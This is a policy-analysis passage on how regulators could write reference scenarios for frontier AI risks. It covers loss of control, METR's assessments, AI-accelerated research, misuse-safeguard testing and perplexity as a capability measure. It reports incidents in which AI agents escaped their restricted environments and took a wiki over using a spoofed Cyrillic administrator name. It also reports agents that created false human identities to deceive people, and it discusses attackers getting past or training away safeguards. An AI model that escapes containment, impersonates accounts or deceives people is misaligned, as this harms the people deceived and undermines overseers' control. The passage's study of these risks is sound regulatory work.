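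chance of lost control = P(able) × P(tries, if able) × P(succeeds, if it tries) × P(no recovery, if it succeeds)

Someone who puts each of the four steps at 10% gets an overall probability of one in 10,000, while someone who puts each at 50% gets about 6%, 625 times as high. Moderate disagreements about each step can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the overall probability. The steps also affect one another, because a model capable enough to escape would probably be harder to shut down afterwards.

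### Tests and small incidents

METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored them. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it robust against serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

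This is the closest thing to a direct assessment of the whole chain, and it relies heavily on judgement. An evaluator can give a model a chance to misbehave, but the model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Tests are also poor at detecting rare tendencies. Suppose an agent attempts something seriously unauthorised once in a million tasks. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a company that runs ten million tasks a day would face about ten attempts in that time.

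The companies also had considerable influence over what the public learned. Any of them could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

Real incidents avoid the artificiality of tests. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major cases in which agents got out of the restricted environments meant to contain them and took unauthorised actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks. They imitated an administrator's account by replacing one letter of its name with a near-identical Cyrillic one. Another case began in a cyber evaluation by AISI, where agents created false human identities to deceive people. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic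 and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that these agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, led to a Senate hearing where METR's president gave evidence (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

These cases are good evidence that containment sometimes fails, but much weaker evidence about whether people could permanently lose control, since people could still regain control in all of them. NERC assumed that moderate and giant storms lie on the same curve. Nobody knows whether that is also true of an agent that borrows a wiki and one that permanently evades its developer.

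The count is probably too low as well. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before it became public. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what models can do. The list of known incidents may be short partly because detection is poor.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

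If AI greatly speeds up AI research, models could acquire dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them, and people may also understand less of the research that produces them.

METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's recent progress on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main figures:

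| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The figure of 1.4 may be low because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

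METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it from continuing over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark trend but not most of that evidence.

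A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If these contribute at rates *c* and *s*, and only methods speed up, a doubling of the total requires methods to improve

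(2*s* + *c*) / *s* = 2 + *c*/*s*

times as fast. That is 2.5 times if computing power used to contribute half as much as methods, and 3 times if it contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this factor to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up by a factor of about 12.

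The result depends a lot on the assumption that the pace rises with the square root of labour. If it rose with labour to the power of two-thirds, the factor would be about 3 to 5 before the adjustment for harder ideas. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used a different method in July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Colleagues at METR disagreed, and the inference assumes that each line of code is as useful as before.

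These figures are evidence about capability and how much time there is to respond, but none of them measures a model's tendency to escape control.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways a company can reach it. The first is to have a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate in a single year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

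Anthropic's account changed quickly that autumn. In its August risk report, the company had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

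In a share-offering document of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after the fact. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

The rule triggered only because it included the words "or expect". METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9, so a rule that required the central estimate to reach 2 would not have triggered. Nor would a rule that required the lower end of the 95% interval to reach 2, since that was 1.5. Benchmark scores also reflect research already done. If progress is now twice as fast, a regulator who waits six months for firmer data allows as much progress as used to take a year.

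Whether to act early depends on the loss each mistake would cause. If a false alarm causes a loss *F* and acting too late causes a loss *L*, acting makes sense once the probability of the event exceeds *F* / (*F* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *F*, the threshold is 10%. TEPCO's executives effectively demanded much stronger proof than this before acting on the tsunami forecast.

Outsiders can hardly check forecasts. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and that METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Experts have also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A company selling shares also has mixed motives, because it wants to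 disclose risks that could lead to lawsuits but may benefit from appearing to be ahead.

It is also unclear what follows from meeting the threshold. Under Anthropic's older policy, each capability level came with required safeguards, and the company had committed to pausing development, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current plan is to record all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and publish risk reports. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in November. By contrast, a grid operator that fails the benchmark test has a year to write a plan.

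### Whether to regulate by it

The argument that loss of control is too speculative a basis for regulation is stronger than its critics usually admit. Every number in such a scenario would be invented, and a regulator could spend years protecting against the wrong version of the danger, much as a sea wall designed from TEPCO's 2008 calculation would probably have failed in 2011. The evidence that AI progress is accelerating is also less clear to outsiders. Mowshowitz, who is far from a sceptic, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it describes software as if it were a person and obscures other issues. A failure to contain agents, or to report that they got out, is arguably a company's failure, which ordinary security and disclosure rules can address without any theory of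 lost control.

That would deal with incidents like the ones so far, but it would not help much with an event from which nobody could recover, because regulators could not learn from it. Those who put severity first therefore favour a worst case set by judgement, as British planners use for solar storms. Mowshowitz thinks AI improving itself rapidly would probably kill everyone, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

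Severity alone, however, cannot determine the rule. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a minute probability seems to justify any precaution, which is the familiar problem with Pascal's wager. The severity of loss of control is a good reason to prepare before it happens, but it gives a regulator little help in choosing between scenarios such as an agent that copies itself to rented servers and one that quietly alters its successor's training.

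A third group would regulate precursors, the measurable developments that would have to come before a disaster. In its 2025 comments on the US government's AI Action Plan, METR listed long-horizon autonomy, automated AI research and the ability to subvert control. It recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research, and preparing rules that could require stronger security and internal controls above some level of capability. It also suggested that large training runs might trigger reporting and outside oversight. The proposed federal power to limit how fast models improve would also regulate a precursor.

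Precursors offer the firmest starting point because people can disagree about the final disaster and still agree on what to measure. Grid operators already act on precursors when they prepare for a storm that satellites have detected but that has not yet arrived. Choosing the right precursor is difficult. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. A rule triggered only by full automation would have missed the acceleration METR reported six months later. Lorica raises the related problem of what should count as AI-driven self-improvement.

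A precursor rule would also depend on information that only the developers have. Anthropic gave METR access by agreement and decided what METR could publish. A regulator with a legal right to the same data could keep it confidential and still check whether a company had crossed the rule's threshold.

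## How an AI reference scenario could be written

Regulators of frontier AI could write a reference scenario now, but they would have to set most of its numbers by judgement. The grid's regulators had far better data, and even they chose a cautious figure from the top of an uncertain range.

### The earlier cases compared

The table compares the reference scenarios for power grids and nuclear plants with the thresholds that AI developers have written for biological misuse.

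| | Grid's solar storm | Nuclear plants' attacker | Fukushima's tsunami | AI developers' biological thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record available | 21 years of magnetic readings | Attacks on other targets, mostly abroad | Past earthquakes and tsunamis on the coast | Very few attacks, plus written tests and laboratory trials |
| Method | Curves extended by eye, then extreme value analysis | Expert judgement of plausible attacks | Highest wave from known earthquakes | Each company's judgement, with expert advice |
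| Who decided | NERC, with FERC's approval | NRC's commissioners | TEPCO, using an engineering society's method | Each developer |
| Main dispute | Averaging, the shape of the tail, latitude | Size of the bomb, weapons, cost | Whether a great earthquake could strike off Fukushima | What counts as "significant" help |
| Duty that followed | Assess the network and fix weaknesses | Guard the plant and face mock attacks | Only small changes before 2011 | Stronger safeguards, which the developer chooses |
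| Revision | NERC proposes a new version or FERC orders one | Commissioners vote, often after an attack elsewhere | No rule required one | When the developer decides |

The strength of the evidence mattered less than what the rules required people to do with it. NRC's specialists had almost no intelligence about threats to nuclear plants, yet their scenario led to regular mock attacks that exposed real weaknesses. TEPCO had a nearly correct calculation of the tsunami's height, but no rule required it to act. AI developers are closer to TEPCO's position because each writes its own scenario and decides when new evidence should change it.

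### The parts of an AI scenario

Each part of the grid's standard has a rough counterpart for the three AI threats.

| Part | Grid | Misuse | Theft of weights | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 8 V/km | A person's skill, money and accounts | A team of a stated size and budget | A model that is assumed to try to escape |
| Scaling | Latitude and rock | Type of access, openness of the weights | Number of sites and staff with access | Tools and permissions |
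| Time profile | Ottawa's record of March 1989 | Hours of effort and months available | Length of the operation | Number and length of tasks |
| Pass mark | No voltage collapse or cascade | Share of testers who succeed | Share of mock thefts that succeed | Share of attempts caught in time |

Loss of control fits this approach least well, because nobody can look up a future model's skill or intentions. But a regulator could assume a model tries to escape, much as the NRC assumes an attack happens, and test whether the developer's monitoring catches it. The result would not show how likely such an attempt is.

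Scaling the scenario is also harder for AI than for the grid. NERC multiplies the benchmark electric field by a factor for each location, but a different type of access to an AI model usually changes which methods an attacker can use. A customer of a chat service can only write prompts. A customer who may retrain the model on new examples can try to train its refusals away, and someone who has downloaded the weights can do so in private, with no account that the company could close. Instead of a multiplier, a regulator would need a list of the methods an attacker could use with each type of access.

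Scaling the number of successful attempts by a product's number of users assumes that attempts rise in proportion to users and succeed at the same rate. Attempts may not rise in proportion, because attackers can choose the product with the weakest safeguards.

The scenario should state both the attacker's hours of work and the period over which they can be spread, because developers respond to attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered tricks. An attacker who works quickly might exploit a trick before the developer blocks it, while one with six months can wait for somebody to publish a new trick.

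### An illustrative scenario for misuse safeguards

The scenario below is only an illustration, and all its numbers are hypothetical. It concerns an ordinary AI product that runs on the developer's own servers.

| Part | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Attacker | One person with a biology degree and no laboratory experience |
| Budget | $20,000 for getting past the safeguards, at $100 per hour of effort |
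| Time | 200 hours, spread over up to six months |
| Access | The public product, through several accounts |
| Knowledge | Every published way of getting around the safeguards |
| Requests | 50 secret questions that stand in for help with a biological attack |
| Other defences | None; sellers of synthetic DNA do not screen their customers |
| What counts as success | Answers that are, on average, at least half as helpful as the same model's answers without safeguards |
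| Pass mark | 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of such attackers would succeed |
| Review | Every six months, and after any major new model or method of attack |

Much of this resembles an example from Clymer and colleagues, some of whom are at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and evaluators plot how many requests each tester has got answered against the hours spent. The evaluators grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).

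The testers should be more competent on average than real novices, so the result errs on the side of caution. Clymer and colleagues also suggest testing account bans separately. In the main test, testers who would have been banned keep working, but evaluators add the time it would take to get a new account to their recorded hours. This stops bans from using up time testers need to look for other weaknesses.

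A second calculation, which Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, turns those hours into an estimate of risk. It starts with how long a novice would need to cause harm without the AI product and how many novices would be willing to spend that long. It then subtracts the time an unprotected model would save and adds the time needed to get past the safeguards. If the model would save a novice 300 hours but its safeguards take 400 hours to defeat, using it would take the novice 100 hours longer than working without it. The weak point is the estimate of how long people are willing to try, because it depends on the judgement of threat experts.

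In the illustrative scenario, an average over 50 questions could hide a serious failure, because an attacker who is stuck on one step needs only one good answer. A regulator could give some questions more weight, or fail any product that answers certain ones.

### When the attacker has ten times the money

The effect of a larger budget depends on how an attacker's chance of success grows with effort. Suppose that every hour has the same chance of success, whatever came before. For safeguards that only just meet the 5% pass mark at 200 hours, the chance of success after *h* hours is then

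1 − 0.95^(*h*/200)

With ten times the budget, the attacker can work for 2,000 hours and has a 40% chance of success. To limit that chance to 5%, the safeguards would have to hold the success rate in a 200-hour test to about 0.5%.

| Budget | Hours | Chance of success against safeguards that just pass at $20,000 | Pass mark on the 200-hour test that would hold this attacker to 5% | Testers needed, if none succeeds |
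|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 200 | 5% | 5% | 59 |
| $200,000 | 2,000 | 40% | 0.5% | 585 |
| $2 million | 20,000 | 99% | 0.05% | About 5,800 |

The last column shows how many testers would all have to fail before a regulator could be 95% confident that the safeguards meet the pass mark. At $20,000 each, 59 testers cost about $1.2 million and 585 cost $11.7 million. Giving 59 testers ten times as long would cost about as much as using 585. The assumed budget therefore affects what the test costs as well as how strong the safeguards must be.

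The assumption of equal hours may be wrong. In its cyber tests, AISI found that multiplying a model's computing budget by a given factor added a roughly constant amount to its performance. If human misuse followed a similar pattern, ten times the money might raise the chance of success from 5% to perhaps 10% instead of 40%. Alternatively, persistence might help more than the assumption implies, because people learn from failed attempts. A regulator would have to measure success at several budgets before relying on either curve, and would face NERC's problem again if it extended the curve far beyond the tested budgets.

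### Risk models and expert estimates

Ideally, the budget and the pass mark would depend on how much harm the safeguards prevent. The most detailed public attempt to estimate this concerns cyber attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware from a criminal group and the disruption of infrastructure by a stronger team. In simplified form, each model calculates

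yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate these factors for attackers who used little or no AI. It used a public catalogue of hackers' techniques to break each attack into steps, and estimated how the factors would change as AI models scored higher on two cyber benchmarks. A computer then drew many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total.

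A hypothetical example shows why all four factors matter. If 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises every factor by half, the expected damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. A test that measured only the chance of success would show an increase from 2% to 3%.

Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor dominated, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. They rightly advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage, since many are estimates. The models are more useful for showing which assumption affects the result most, and therefore what a regulator should measure next.

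Most of those estimates came from the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, chose this method because historical data are scarce. It aims to cover all four risks in the EU code, but the researchers started with cyber attacks, where there is more evidence.

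The nine experts in the Delphi study assessed only one of the nine attacks. Their estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for a regulator, who most needs help with the hardest tasks. The biology forecasts also showed that experts' predictions can be far from what a laboratory later measures.

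For the other scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but often lower estimates for quantities and a lower total risk. They were also more confident than the humans, especially about highly capable AI. A regulator could use such simulations to find gaps in a risk model, but counting them as independent experts on a panel would make the panel's estimates look more certain than they are.

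A scenario can be written before this work matures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another companion paper, concluded from practice in cyber security that producing sound numbers requires a coherent scenario first.

### How much risk to allow

Even a perfect risk model would not determine how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls this level the risk tolerance and argues that regulators should set it through a democratic process. Under the framework, the tolerance is then translated into pairs of measurable thresholds, so that a model with a given level of dangerous ability must have safeguards of a given strength. A developer that cannot provide those safeguards must stop development until it can.

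The illustrative scenario can show how the pairs work. Suppose 20 people a year try to misuse a product, and 1% of those who get past its safeguards go on to cause an epidemic. If *p* is the share who get past the safeguards, the expected number of epidemics is 20 × *p* × 0.01 a year. A tolerance of one epidemic in 100 years gives *p* = 5%, the pass mark in the illustration. If a more capable model raised the 1% to 2%, the pass mark would have to fall to 2.5%.

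Few people would accept an AI product that caused an epidemic every century. A tolerance of one epidemic in 10,000 years, matching the standard for natural hazards at British nuclear plants, would require a pass mark of 0.05%. Proving that the product meets that mark would take about 6,000 testers, so the developer would need other kinds of evidence for strict tolerances.

The examples of risk tolerances in the literature differ widely. Campos and colleagues give an illustrative tolerance of no more than a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses a chance below one in 10 million a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The harms are different and neither figure is a recommendation, but a millionfold gap shows how far the field is from an agreed number.

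The US aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can support that figure with data on how often parts fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that numerical estimates of AI risk often come from expert judgment instead. A regulator could still set a tolerance for AI as a statement of policy, as long as nobody took passing a test as proof that the risk was below that tolerance.

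### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, with evidence for each step, that the risks of using a system for a stated purpose are acceptably low. The developer usually writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues list four components: the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. The reader should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

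Safety cases spread through the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older rules thought companies were following design requirements without examining the safety of the whole system. Fixed scenarios drew a similar complaint after Fukushima. Safety cases also suit AI because developers can use whatever evidence fits their product.

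There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that critics think they give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Developers have an incentive to write a persuasive argument, and a regulator with a small staff may struggle to find any flaws in it.

A common scenario would make the reviewer's job easier. The developer would have to show that its safeguards withstand at least the stated attacker, and could add evidence about stronger or different ones. Clymer and colleagues' example depends on the claim that the product's only danger is help to novices along one route. A developer would have to support that claim separately, because a test against the reference attacker would not test it.

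### Perplexity as a common unit

A storm's field strength is a single number that engineers can compare across years and places. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a similar measure for AI models (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence* argued that developers could use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards, and included OpenAI's own figures.

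Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely fragments. Lower values are better. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks became too easy.

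Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They argued that careful companies would otherwise fall behind, and said OpenAI had incurred "a real competitive cost" when it paused work on its most capable models in September. But they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

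Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

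*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

Kaplan also objected that a developer could change its training to worsen the measured loss without making the model less capable. And a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

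Kaplan works for a competitor, but OpenAI's own data make the first objection convincing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they split text into fragments differently and train on different data. Measuring loss per character would solve the splitting problem but not the data problem. Mowshowitz still considers the measure highly useful, especially for tracking one company's progress.

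Perplexity is also hard to use in a reference scenario because nobody can convert it into the chance that a novice succeeds at something dangerous. Engineers, by contrast, can convert volts per kilometre into amps and then into a transformer's temperature. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. In addition, perplexity describes only the model, whereas a test of safeguards has to describe the attacker.

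Perplexity could work better as a trigger. A regulator might require a new round of testing whenever the perplexity of a developer's models fell by a set amount, or when any of the measures Kaplan wants to add changed sharply. These are a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Using several triggers would make it harder for a developer to avoid a test by distorting one measure.

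Computing power is another candidate. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model under California's SB 53. A fixed threshold for training compute can therefore go out of date. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computing power a company uses to improve its models. The limit would cover some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up progress.

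*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what they use their chips for, and estimates that thorough audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. These measures would regulate the speed of progress. They could give regulators more time to test safeguards, but they would not show whether the safeguards were good enough.

### How often to revise it

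AI doesn't follow a stable pattern as the sun does, so a scenario could be out of date before its next review. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 7,000-fold in the 60 months between the grid's assessments, but only 2.4-fold in six months.

Short review cycles limit the damage from a bad forecast, because the regulator only has to predict a few months ahead. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers keep testing after release and forecast the risk one month ahead, which they assume is long enough to fix a problem. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could allow for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and lapse once a model exceeds that allowance. Developers already retest their models often, but nobody has yet tried a short, compulsory cycle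 with a common AI scenario.

Frequent changes also make results harder to compare, which is another reason to keep the attacker's description stable and change only the requests and methods. When a regulator does change the description, it could run the old and new versions once on the same model to show how much the change itself affects the results.

### Training to the test

Developers who know the test can tune their safeguards to pass it without otherwise improving them. A filter might learn to block 50 known questions but miss others. Some benchmark builders already keep some of their questions private, but when testers send secret questions to a developer's servers, the developer can record them. Each set of secret questions may therefore be safe to use only once, unless the tests run on computers that the developer can't monitor.

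US bank stress tests show how a reference scenario could be changed regularly. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began them in 2009 and now publishes a new hypothetical recession each year. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 33%. The Fed uses its own models to estimate what each large bank would lose over nine quarters. The further a bank's capital falls in the test, the more capital it must hold afterwards, so the requirement doesn't depend on a single pass mark.

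A published policy keeps the Fed from choosing the recession arbitrarily. Unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10%. The test applies mainly to loans and investments that banks held before they saw the scenario, so banks cannot rearrange their holdings to get a better result. An AI regulator could copy this by having developers hand over a fixed version of the model and its safeguards before testers receive that year's requests.

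Rewriting the scenario every year does not ensure that it covers every risk. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet subject to the Fed's stress test, and even if it had been, the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 assumed falling interest rates. The Fed has since added exploratory scenarios, which look for unexpected weaknesses without affecting how much capital banks must hold. An AI regulator could use similar scenarios for threats it understands too poorly to justify penalties.

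### Secrecy and outside checks

A detailed scenario for biological misuse could help an attacker, so parts of it would have to stay secret, as parts of the NRC's scenario do. But a regulator could publish more of an AI scenario than the NRC does of its own. The attacker's skill, budget and hours reveal little, as does the pass mark, so the regulator could publish all of these and classify only the requests, the successful methods and the guide for grading answers.

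Secrecy makes it harder, though not impossible, to check a regulator's choices. GAO's auditors examined how NRC had revised its hypothetical attacker and reported publicly on the process without revealing the details. The Fed has also had to weigh secrecy against public scrutiny. It long withheld parts of its models, partly because banks might tailor their holdings to them. Banking groups sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on each year's scenario.

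Outside checks matter most because the industry will probably help write any AI scenario. A regulator could ask developers about methods and plausibility first and about cost later, and record each answer separately. The NRC failed to do this in 2003.

Los Alamos's recalculation of the power grid's benchmark solar storm shows how useful such checks can be. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is a partial trial of the same idea for AI, limited by the company's control over what METR could publish.

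A regulator could also release each anonymous tester's hours and scores, without the questions or answers. Other researchers could then fit their own curves and check whether ten times the budget raises an attacker's chance of success to 10% or to 40%.
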